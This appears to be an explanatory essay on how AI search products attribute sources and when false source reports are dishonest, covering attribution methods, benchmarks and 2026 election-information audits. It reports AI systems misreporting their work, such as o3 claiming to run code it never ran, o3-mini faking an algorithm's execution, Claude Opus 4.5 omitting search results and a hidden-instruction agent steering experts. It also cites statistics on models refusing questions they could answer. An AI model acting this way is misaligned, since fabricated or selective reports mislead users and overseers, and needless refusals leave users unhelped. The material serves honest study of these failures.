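| The page gives nine as the time of last entry, and the model mistakes this for closing time | "From the museum's page" | No | Yes | Yes |

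A citation is *correct* if the cited source supports the claim, and *faithful* if the system relied on that source. A user who only wants to know when a museum closes needs a correct citation. Faithfulness matters more when the facts may change. If the museum updates its page next month with an earlier closing time, a system that relies on the page will give the new time, while one that relies on its weights may keep giving the old time and linking to a page that contradicts it.

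Audits of AI search products mostly test whether citations are correct. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023) had people check the answers of four such products. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a broader audit, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. The makers of the products in both audits have since replaced or changed them, so the rates may be quite different now. Neither audit could show whether a cited page had caused an answer, because the judges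 saw only the answer and its sources.

### Measuring whether a source caused an answer

One way to test whether a passage caused an answer is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. *ContextCite*, a method that Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, does this systematically. The software divides the context into *n* parts, such as sentences, and removes random combinations of them. Each time, it measures the probability *p* that the model would still produce its original answer. It then looks for weights *w* that best fit the results:

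log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*v*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if part *i* was present and 0 if the software removed it, and *b* is a constant. A part with a large positive weight made the answer much more likely. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on only a few parts of the context.

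An example with plain probabilities shows how this can expose a citation that is correct but not faithful. Suppose a search returns the museum's page and a guidebook page, and both give nine. The assistant answers "nine" and cites the museum's page. The table gives invented probabilities of that answer for two models, one whose weights lack the museum's hours and one whose weights already encode nine.

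| Pages in the context | Weights lack the hours | Weights encode nine |
|---|---|---|
| Museum's page and guidebook | 95% | 97% |
| Museum's page only | 95% | 97% |
| Guidebook only | 90% | 96% |
| Neither | 20% | 95% |

For the model that lacks the hours, adding the museum's page raises the probability by 5 points when the guidebook is present and by 75 when it isn't, an average of 40. For the model that encodes nine, the increases are 1 and 2 points, an average of 1.5. Both models give the same answer with the same link, and the page supports that answer, but by this test only the model that lacked the hours relied on the page. If we removed just one page, we would miss this because the guidebook makes up for the loss, so ContextCite tries many combinations.

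A low score still doesn't prove that the model ignored the page. Removing the page shows only what the model would have answered without it. If the weights could have supplied the same answer, the model may have used the page even though removing it changes little.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave that name to the problem that arises when retrieved text and parametric memory agree, so that nobody can tell from the output which of them the model used. The problem is probably common, because the documents that systems search often overlap with the text that models learned from.

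Changing the passage gives more information than removing it. In October 2026 Yu, Xing and colleagues published a second paper, also called *The Attribution Blind Spot*, which uses the capital of France as an example. A model may answer "Paris" with or without a passage that names Paris, but if researchers edit the passage to name Rome, it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In one set of 120 questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer from its weights, it gave the expected answer to 119 when the passage agreed. When the passage contradicted its weights, it followed the passage 75 times, kept its own answer 37 times and gave some other answer 8 times. So for nearly a third of the questions, the model would have seemed to rely on the passage when it agreed with the weights, but kept its own answer when it didn't. Following the edited passage doesn't prove that the model had used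 the original one, though, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments can't identify the source of an answer when the passage and the weights agree.

ContextCite's scores were a fairly good guide to these choices. Given one case where the model followed the passage and one where it didn't, they ranked the two correctly 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A second measure, the size of the difference between the model's internal states when it read the edited passage and when it read the agreeing one, ranked 96% of such pairs correctly. These figures come from only 112 questions.

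A model's internal states might indicate where a claim came from even where the answers agree. In their first paper, Yu and colleagues compared the states of nine models with and without a document in the context. They used 250 Wikipedia passages for each model, half from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training, and half from after February 2018. Their method correctly ranked 71 to 95% of pairs of older and newer passages, compared with 55 to 60% for methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text. This showed at most that a model had seen a document before, which makes an answer from memory possible but doesn't show that the model gave one.

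Even that result needs caution, because Wikipedia articles from different years may differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues used Pythia for their second paper, a family of models whose training text is public, so they knew exactly which passages each model had seen. On 3,994 passages, their new measure ranked about 51% of pairs correctly, no better than chance. The Pythia models were much smaller than the original nine, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But nobody can yet tell from a model's internal state whether a particular correct answer came from the page or from the weights.

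### Whether models recognise their own words

It should be easier for a model to tell its own words from someone else's, because both are in the conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested this with a task that psychologists use on people. In some trials the researchers gave a model a pair of words and had it repeat the second. In others they gave it one word and had it make up a partner. They then asked whether the second word had come from outside or from the model. The model had written the word in both cases, so it had to work out whether the researchers had written it first.

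When asked within the same trial, all six models recognised every word they had made up. They did less well on words they had received, though larger models generally did better. When the researchers spread the steps over several messages, Llama 3.3 was right about all of the received words, while a version of Gemma 3, one of the smallest models, was right about only 48%. Many of the errors started earlier, when a model failed to repeat the word correctly.

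The pattern reversed when the models completed a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the words they had received but only 38% of the words they had generated, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to attribute their own words to the researchers. One version of Gemma 3 misidentified the source of all its own words in 376 of 400 runs. People also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw, though perhaps for different reasons.

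Some of this was a bias towards one answer rather than a complete inability. A model that always replied "from outside" would score 100% on the words it received and 0% on its own, for an average of 50%. The six models averaged 57%, only slightly better. When the researchers told them after each answer whether they were right, the gap between the two kinds of word almost vanished, but the average stayed at 57%. One model started swapping the two answers, which lowered the average. The models' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right.

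These were open models released in 2024 and 2025, and current products may do much better. The error would matter more for an agent on a long task than it does with word pairs. If an agent guesses a museum's closing time early on and later mistakes the guess for something the user told it, it has no reason to check. It may then save the guess as the user's statement, adding to the errors that Mao and colleagues found in saved notes.

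### How a model produces a source report

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what happens inside a model when someone asks where its answer came from. They started with 155 simple facts, such as the capital of France. For each fact, they wrote one-sentence documents that stated it, contradicted it, concerned something else of the same kind, or were irrelevant, such as "Snow melted slowly on the hills." Four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, each read a document and answered a question. The researchers told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their own knowledge, and otherwise to use that knowledge. They then asked each model to give the source of its answer as "context" or "knowledge".

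They considered three hypotheses about how the model produces this report:

- It rereads the document and reports "context" if the document matches its answer.
- It judges whether the answer fits the information in its weights, and reports "knowledge" if it does.
- It relies on a trace that the process of answering left in its internal state.

To test them, Afendulev and colleagues used a model's internal vectors. As Beckmann and Butlin emphasise, a model keeps these vectors from earlier text and draws on them as it continues. The same question leaves different vectors when it follows different documents. The researchers could therefore let a model answer, change some of the stored vectors, and only then ask about the source.

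In the test of rereading, a model read a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then removed the document's vectors or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document. The model still reported "context" as its source every time, even though after a replacement it could quote the new document, which didn't mention Tokyo. When a model had answered "Paris" from its weights, inserting a document stating that Paris is the capital never changed its report from "knowledge" to "context".

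They then took two runs in which a model had given the same correct answer, one with a supporting document and one without. They copied the vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the documents in place. In all four models, every report changed to match the run the vectors came from. Because the answer and the weights were the same throughout, judging one against the other can't fully explain the reports, which depended on a trace from the earlier processing.

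In the two smaller models, the researchers also found directions in the vectors that controlled the report. Pushing the vectors far enough along these directions reversed 98.9 to 100% of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. In the main tests of this kind, the models could still repeat their answer and quote the document word for word. They therefore had all the information needed to identify the report as wrong, but they gave it anyway. This resembles human source monitoring, in which people use the features of a memory to judge where it came from and can be wrong when those features are misleading.

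It is less clear whether the trace shows that the model *used* the document or only that a relevant document was *available*. When the document correctly names Paris, the models report "context", but the researchers had checked that they also answer "Paris" without the document. The document may therefore have made no difference, in which case the report is false. In three of the four models, copying just the vectors for the question changed 75 to 100% of the reports in these tests, while copying just those for the answer changed at most 3%. This makes a false report more likely, because most of the trace was in place before the model had written its answer and so can't simply record how the answer came about.

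There is also evidence that the trace is related to which source the model uses. When Afendulev and colleagues pushed the vectors along the same directions while the model was answering, the source of the answer often changed, even though the instructions favoured the original source. Between 51 and 71% of answers switched from the document to the weights, and 73 to 85% switched the other way. The researchers conclude that the trace might represent availability, use or both.

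The study explains how these models produce source reports but doesn't measure how often those reports are true. The researchers kept only the runs in which the answer and report matched what they expected, which was 92 to 100% of runs in most conditions. They used short documents and one wording of the source question, although the main results also held for some Wikipedia paragraphs.

The results suggest a practical problem for deployed systems. Software that manages a long conversation may drop a retrieved page from the context to save space and then reprocess the remaining text, so the vectors for the question and answer are computed without the page. If the user then asks where the closing time came from, the model may report that it already knew the time, when it had read it on the page a few minutes earlier. The software could avoid this by recording which pages it placed in the context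 for each answer.

### Searches and programs that never ran

Some source reports concern events outside the model, such as running a program or opening a page. These are much easier to check than reports about what happened inside the network, because the harness carries out every tool call and can log it. If an assistant claims to have run code to work out tonight's closing time and the log contains no such call, the claim is false.

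In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had made many false claims of this kind. The model had no tool for running code in the tests. When a user asked for a prime number, the model gave one and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

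One explanation Transluce offered is that o3 lacked the information it needed to report how it had reached an answer. OpenAI's software removed o3's written reasoning from the context after each answer. When a user asked how o3 had found a number, the model no longer had the reasoning behind it, so it could only admit this or make up a plausible story. But this can't explain the initial claim to have run a program, since o3 made that claim before any reasoning had been removed.

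Developers now test for invented tool use and report the results in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Earlier models often wrote out a tool call and invented its result, as if a database or another program had replied. Mythos Preview instead stated that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative. It passed 84.8% of the tests involving a missing capability, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. On tests where the request relied on material missing from the context, it passed 93.8%, up from 80.8%.

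Models' reports on work they really did have also improved. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis of the June 2026 system card, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Test results may not match everyday use, so Anthropic also had Claude screen 886 sessions in which people coded with a near-final version of Mythos 5. The most common problem, found 41 times, was stating an unverified guess as fact. This count leaves out any cases Claude failed to recognise.

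Some false reports begin with a fault in the harness, the software surrounding the model. By June 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reported that when one of several simultaneous tool calls failed, the others could be left without results, and the model sometimes invented the missing results. As a simple remedy, the harness can withhold a claim that a task is complete until the log contains a tool call that confirms it. A similar check could compare "I looked at the museum's site" with the log of pages opened. A match would show that the model received the page, but not that its answer came from it.

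### When a wrong source report is dishonest

A false source report is dishonest only if the system knowingly misleads the user. Afendulev and colleagues copied vectors from one run to another, which made models report "context" for answers that had come from the weights. Those reports were errors, much like a person's false memory, because the models' only trace of the source was wrong. A report may be dishonest if the model has accurate information about the source, that information is available to the process that produces the report, and the model still reports something else.

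One view is that o3's claims were dishonest because it should have been able to tell that it had no tool. Its context listed the available tools, and no tool had returned a result. Mowshowitz's 2025 post *o3 Is a Lying Liar* takes this view. The opposing view is that o3 was imitating people. One user reported that it claimed to have needed a weekend to read some documents, which had taken it 36 seconds. A person given the same task might truthfully say the same, and a lie that made the model look slow had no obvious benefit. Claiming to have tested whether a number was prime is different because it makes a doubtful answer look reliable. But a competent programmer would also say this, so we can't tell from the words alone whether the model was deceiving or imitating.

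A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether a false claim about how it produced an answer was deliberate. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written, which it could not do. They point out that when a model without visible reasoning falsely claims to have done such work, the cause could be hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception. They report that o3-mini's reasoning often revealed that the deception was intentional. If a model writes in its reasoning that it can't run the algorithm and will give a plausible result, then tells the user that it ran every step, this is strong evidence of dishonesty. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a model's written account of its own processing may not show what produced the answer, as Afendulev and colleagues note from earlier research.

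A system can also mislead by leaving a source out. According to *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the card, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.5 that it could use a search tool whose results the user wouldn't see, and then inserted fake results. In some runs the model left out what the results said about Anthropic. Anthropic called this the most concerning single example of behaviour related to deception that it saw during training. The model had the results in its context, though it might have rightly doubted them. But a user who asks for a search wants to know what it found, so an honest answer would mention the results and explain the doubt.

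Many false source reports probably fall between these cases. Suppose the harness has dropped the museum's page and the search log, and the user asks, "Where did you get that?" The model has no reliable information about the source, but it answers "From the museum's website" because that is where such information usually comes from. This presents a guess as a record, which breaks the knowledge norm of assertion just as an unqualified answer about the closing time would, even though the model isn't hiding anything and may be right. It could truthfully say that it no longer has a record of the source, and then search again.

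## Judging honesty in the bare model and in the deployed system

An honesty test can examine the bare model, the model with documents that the tester supplies, or the finished product, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others. If the harness drops the record of where a closing time came from and the model guesses the source, one tester might blame the model for guessing, while another might blame the product for losing the record. Both could be right, because they are judging different things.

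### What each test holds fixed

| Test | What the tester controls | What the tester compares | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book factual test | The question, with no search or documents | The answer and the truth | The model lacks the fact and guesses |
| Faithfulness test | The question and the documents | The answer and the documents | The model ignores, distorts or adds to the documents |
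| Test of belief against statement | The question, the context and a pressure to say something false | What the model states under pressure and what it answers without it | The model asserts what it quasi-believes to be false |
| Product audit | The user's question and the account or interface | The answer, its citations and the truth | Users get false or misleading answers, whatever the cause |

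A closed-book test can identify a model's errors but can't establish whether they are lies, since a model that gives a museum's old closing time may be sincerely reporting its quasi-belief. The test is more informative if the tester counts wrong answers separately from refusals. Two models may each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one may get the remaining 40 wrong while the other responds "I don't know" to them.

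*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that have no proper answer because they contain a false premise, ask for something nobody knows or leave out a necessary detail. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined for the right reason in 28.5% of cases and answered as if nothing were wrong in 68.8%. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and didn't tell them they could decline, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

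In a faithfulness test, the documents determine the right answer. If the supplied page gives a museum's closing time as six, "six" is correct even if the museum is open until nine. A model can therefore score well by accepting everything in the documents. A test that uses only misleading documents has the opposite fault, because it rewards a model that rejects everything in them. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this by also presenting the same question with correct context, so a model that always rejects the context loses marks.

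To find lies, a tester needs evidence of what the model believes. MASK, a benchmark that researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions about the same fact. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for instance by having it promote a company with an embarrassing record. If the model's neutral answers agree with one another but contradict its statement under pressure, the researchers count the statement as a lie. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answers with the truth, and found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

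In a product audit, the company controls nearly everything except the question and may change the model, the search engine or the instructions during the audit. But only a product audit examines what users receive.

### Fixing the context in which belief is measured

MASK's comparison works only if the model has the same information when it gives both answers. If a model answers after reading a web page, but the tester measures its belief without the page, the tester can mistake an honest answer for a lie or a lie for an honest answer.

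| Weights | Context | Answer | Verdict if belief is measured without the context | Verdict if it is measured with the evidence in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | The museum's current page gives nine | "Nine" | Lie | Honest |
| Nine | A notice announces closing at six tonight, and the operator's instructions are to say nine | "Nine" | Honest | Lie |

In the first case, the model has sensibly revised its answer but would be marked down for it. In the second, the model misleads the user but passes the test because its false statement happens to match the outdated information in its weights. Context matters even without search results. Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on the reasoning that came before the question.

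A tester can deal with this by saving the context, including any retrieved pages, just before the model answers, then making two copies, one with the pressure and one without. Live search has to be off in both, or the museum could update its page between the two answers and make an honest model look inconsistent.

Deciding what counts as pressure is harder. Suppose the museum runs the assistant itself and instructs it to tell visitors that the museum closes at nine. The instruction pushes the model towards an answer, but it is also excellent evidence, because the museum sets its own hours. Deleting the instruction removes a good reason to believe the answer, but if the tester keeps it, the supposedly neutral answer may still be influenced by pressure. One compromise is to replace the instruction with a plain statement that the museum's staff say it closes at nine. This keeps most of the evidence,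 but the tester has to make such a judgement for every instruction.

To judge a whole product's honesty, a tester would have to compare its answers with its own records as well as question the model. For example, a travel assistant's database may list a private event tonight, but if the model never received that record, no neutral question to the model will reveal it. A mismatch between the answer and the records would show that the product had better information than it passed on, but not that anyone meant to deceive.

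### When a search fails to find the answer

A model with search should detect when the results don't contain the answer. It can fail by answering anyway, or by refusing a question it could have answered from its weights.

Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, tested the first kind of failure in Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They gave it sets of Wikipedia pages that didn't contain the answer and told it to say when the answer was missing. It gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of them showing how to decline, made no significant difference.

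In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that open Llama and Qwen models with about 7 billion weights refused too often. They first established which questions each model could answer alone, then added ten retrieved passages. When all ten were irrelevant, the models often refused questions they could answer without any passages.

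The passages also affected how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, which for *N* answers is

(1/*N*) Σ (*c*<sub>*i*</sub> − *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's confidence in answer *i*, and *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always reported 50% would score 0.25. The researchers had the models answer each question 16 times and took the share of matching answers as the confidence.

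| Passages in the context | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant ones | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One with the answer and nine irrelevant ones | 0.026 | 0.078 |

One useful passage made a large difference even among nine useless ones. The harm from irrelevant passages is less certain because it depends on the method of measuring confidence. When Llama instead stated its confidence as part of its answer, its score improved from 0.445 without passages to 0.139 with ten irrelevant ones. All these scores leave out the questions the models refused to answer.

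Gemini answered too often and the smaller models refused too often, but these findings are compatible because the two studies applied different policies. Wang and his co-authors required answers to come from the pages, so a model that ignored the pages and answered correctly from memory would presumably have failed too. Zhou's group wanted the models to use their memory when the passages were no help. An engineer has to choose between these policies before calling a refusal right or wrong. A refusal is often better than an old memory when the fact can change, as opening hours do, but is merely unhelpful when the fact is as stable as the capital of France.

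In *RefusalBench* (2025), which tested more than 30 models, some refused over 60% of the questions they could have answered, while others answered confidently even though the documents had serious defects. When there were several documents, even the leading models were less than 50% accurate at identifying the right reason for refusing. Models that answered more accurately were not reliably better at refusing when they should.

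Training can improve a model's refusals or make them worse. When Zhou's group taught models to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond their knowledge, the models refused even more questions that they could have answered. Training them on a mixture of helpful and unhelpful passages reduced the problem, but better refusals did not always make the models more accurate or better calibrated.

Xie's group made the most direct comparison of a model with and without search. Their questions take two to five steps of reasoning, and the flaw may come at any step. A question might ask which museums are in the town where the first person to walk on Mars was born. In the search condition, each model could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times.

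With search, correct refusals became rarer in nine of the ten models. They fell from 34.4% to 16.2% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 31.6% to 17.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.4 changed less, from 28.5% to 25.2%, because it lost about 92 of its roughly 253 correct refusals but correctly declined about 63 other questions. Only Qwen3.5-397B improved, reaching 42.9%, the best score with search.

Xie and colleagues suggest that finding some of the links in a chain pushes a model to complete it. Their results fit this explanation, since every model did better when the flaw came at the end. Qwen3.5-397B correctly declined 55.4% of those questions but only about 30% of those with an earlier flaw. Missing details were the hardest to notice, and no model declined more than 11.6% of questions with missing details for the right reason. For example, a user who asks "Is the museum open until nine?" without naming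 the museum may get a confident answer about whichever museum the search finds.

When the models did decline, they gave the right reason at least 84.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is committing to a refusal. But this figure covers only the cases in which a model declined, so it doesn't show that the models noticed the flaw when they answered anyway. The results also call for caution because the models weren't using extended reasoning, another model graded the answers and agreed with people on 87% of a sample, and about a tenth of the questions that people inspected failed a quality check. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that search makes a system more honest about its ignorance just because it supplies more facts.

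### How the levels come apart

| | The product rarely misleads | The product often misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **The model admits what it doesn't know** | Records are current, searches find the right page and users can see the source | Records are stale, searches find the wrong museum or the instructions hide the source |
| **The model guesses when unaided** | Searches nearly always find a current page, and software blocks most answers without one | Searches often fail and nothing stops the guesses |

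The software around a model can matter more than the model. Suppose one product uses a model that guesses whenever it lacks the answer, and half its guesses are wrong. The product's search finds a current page for 98% of questions, and a filter blocks 90% of the unsupported answers. Assuming the model reads the pages correctly, 0.1% of questions get a wrong answer (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5). A second product uses a model that never guesses and repeats its database faithfully, but 15% of the entries are out of date, so 15% of questions get a wrong answer. These numbers are invented, but the 2026 American elections produced examples of both situations.

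Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that anything current about an election has to come from pages the model finds. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes what people saw when they monitored chatbots before California's primary. Answers based on web searches included breaking news within hours, but some answers based on training described a candidate's 2020 run for president and left out that the same person was now running for governor. A closed-book test would have given a poor idea of how the same chatbots answer with search.

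The opposite failure began with Wedgewood Polls, a polling firm that admitted on 20 October 2026 that it had been making up its data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of about 152,000 AI answers in the nonprofit's collection quoted Wedgewood's figures. None of those answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited well-known poll aggregators, which had included the fake numbers in their tables. Of 122 answers about races in Georgia, 34 presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none that the nonprofit reviewed questioned the firm.

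A model that copied those tables accurately would pass a faithfulness test, and if it believed them, it would also pass a test of whether its statements match its beliefs. Even a good citation wouldn't have helped, because the respectable sites it named had also been deceived. An answer that named the polling firm and noted the firm's lack of a track record would have given readers a reason to doubt the tables.

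An AI system's instructions can cause it to mislead users even if none of its documents are false. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) discusses an Anthropic study in which an agent helped experts with a task while following a hidden instruction to favour one side. The experts' decisions went the agent's way 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lasser notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, so people might resist more on matters they care about. An agent could produce this effect by choosing which true sentences to include, and a tester who checked each sentence against the documents would find no errors.

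### Audits of election and news answers

Innovating for the Public Good had collected those answers for an audit of seven AI products, covering 63 close races in the November 2026 midterms. Its questions were common searches, copied word for word from Google's suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained at least one wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

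One product name can refer to several deployed systems. People can use a model through the company's own app, while other companies' software sends text to the same model through a developer interface. The app includes instructions, search settings and safeguards that may be missing from, for example, a travel company's or local newspaper's product built on the developer interface, unless that company adds its own. An audit of the app is therefore weak evidence about other companies' products, and an audit through the developer interface is weak evidence about what voters see in the app.

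The product also changed during the audit. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would use official voting information from a database run by the nonprofit Democracy Works (The News International, *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms*, 2026). An October sample may mix answers from before and after the change.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of American conversations in the Claude app during one week before the announcement. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share above 5% on Election Day and reports that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. Those referrals don't refute the audit, because an answer can link to the right election office and still give the wrong deadline.

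Access to a good database doesn't guarantee good answers. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides, covering every county in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic already had partnerships for election data, but ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many of the errors came from websites the chatbots cited, some of which seemed to be partly AI-generated.

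Error rates from different audits are hard to compare. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of the voting answers in another study were incomplete or outdated. The lower figure of 13.9% leaves out answers that were merely incomplete, so it doesn't show that the products had improved. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a product that refuses more questions may make fewer false statements while helping fewer voters. In the nonprofit's audit, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

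AI answers about news can have problems other than factual error. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that journalists in the October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The study found major accuracy problems in only about 20%. The journalists also marked answers down for missing context and for presenting opinion as fact, so an answer could fail even if every sentence in it was true. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, similarly describes chatbots that got facts right but lacked context and judgement, which sometimes made conspiracy theories look more legitimate.

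In July 2026 the European Broadcasting Union called for enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of the news they generate. One of its managers, Luis Jiménez, complained that these companies hide the bylines and editorial principles that audiences use to judge journalism. Links only partly make up for this, because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. For the rest, the wording of the answer has to convey any doubt about the source.

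### Who answers for which failure

An audit can show that a product misled someone, but it usually can't show which component was at fault. At least three parties may be involved. The *developer* trains the model, the *deployer* builds and runs the product, and the *owner of the store* maintains the records that the product searches.

| Failure | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who else could have caught it |
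|---|---|---|
| The model answers although no passage contains the answer | The developer, through training | The deployer, by blocking unsupported answers |
| The search returns another museum's page | The deployer or its search supplier | The developer, by training the model to check names and places |
| A database entry is out of date | The owner of the store | The deployer, by showing the entry's date |
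| The instructions hide an important source or favour one option | The deployer | The developer, by training the model to refuse such instructions |
| A source contains invented data | The source's author | The owner of the store, by checking who the author is |

One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic is both developer and deployer of the Claude app, while Democracy Works owns the voting data. When a travel company builds an assistant on Claude and buys opening hours from a third firm, three companies share the work. Democracy Works accepts a continuing duty to maintain its data as part of what it sells, and its *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* argues that AI products need current data and partners who can maintain it. Democracy Works has a commercial interest in that argument, but someone does have to keep a database up to date after delivering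 it.

A company can fail to prevent an error without being dishonest. Wedgewood lied about its polls, but the sites that collected them and the AI companies were at most careless. Any of them that learned of the admission and kept presenting the numbers as real would be dishonest too. It can be hard to say when a large company has learned something, as the court cases about collective knowledge showed.

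Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to disclose when AI generated a text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. *AI Transparency in European News Media* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026) explains that the rule does not stop newsrooms from using AI. The rule covers the text's origin but not its accuracy, so a clearly labelled answer that gives last year's opening hours would comply.

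Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands it must follow. It also asks Claude to judge how reliable these inputs are. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be more sceptical of a poor website. The constitution also says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, and should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

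OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, had similar rules in its 2025 versions. Instructions in tool outputs had no authority over the model. The model was not to mislead users by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The rule against misleading users was a default that explicit instructions from OpenAI, the business that built the product or the user could override.

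Under either set of rules, a deployer may keep the name of its database confidential. An instruction not to mention retrieval, like Digital Andy's, is therefore acceptable in many products. But if a user asks whether the assistant looked something up, falsely denying it is dishonest, even if the deployer's instructions call for it. Hiding the age of an old page is less clear, but the date could well change a visitor's plans, so the model should mention it whatever the deployer prefers.

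These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. The documents also can't correct errors in a database. A model could follow every rule about tool results and still send visitors to a closed museum because it had no sign that the database entry was wrong.

### One standard or several

The first argument for judging the whole system by a single standard is that the user receives one answer and can't see which component produced it. If the assistant gives her the wrong closing time, the error affects her the same way whether the model's weights or the database was out of date. A single standard also stops each company from blaming the next. The deployer chose the model, the database and the instructions, and can test them together before anyone relies on them.

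*Beyond Epistemia* adds a philosophical reason to judge the whole practice, including the users and institutions around the product. Critics often compare an isolated model with a person who has colleagues, records and institutions to correct her mistakes. A telescope doesn't see and a database doesn't remember as people do, but both contribute to knowledge when people control their use, check the results and take responsibility for them.

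The strongest reason for separate standards is that dishonesty requires knowledge. A product with outdated records and a product that deliberately conceals tonight's early closing may mislead the same number of visitors, but only the second deceives them. A single score for both would fail to distinguish carelessness from lying. It could also reward a product for refusing nearly every request.

A good result for the whole system can also conceal a weak model. In the invented example above, a filter keeps a guessing model's errors down to 0.1% of questions. If another company uses the model without the filter, and its search also fails 2% of the time, wrong answers rise tenfold, to 1%. If that company offers no search, half of the model's guesses will reach users as wrong answers. The second company can't learn this from an audit of the first company's product. It needs the developer's closed-book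 results and results with search like those of Xie's group.

It makes sense to hold the deployer to one standard for what its users are told, and developers and owners of data stores to separate standards for what they supply. The deployer can be at fault for a misleading answer even if nobody lied. A charge of dishonesty needs more evidence: the instructions, the retrieved passages with their dates, and the model's exact output. If the deployer doesn't keep these records, nobody can tell whether the model invented a closing time, repeated an old one, or followed an instruction to conceal the new one.
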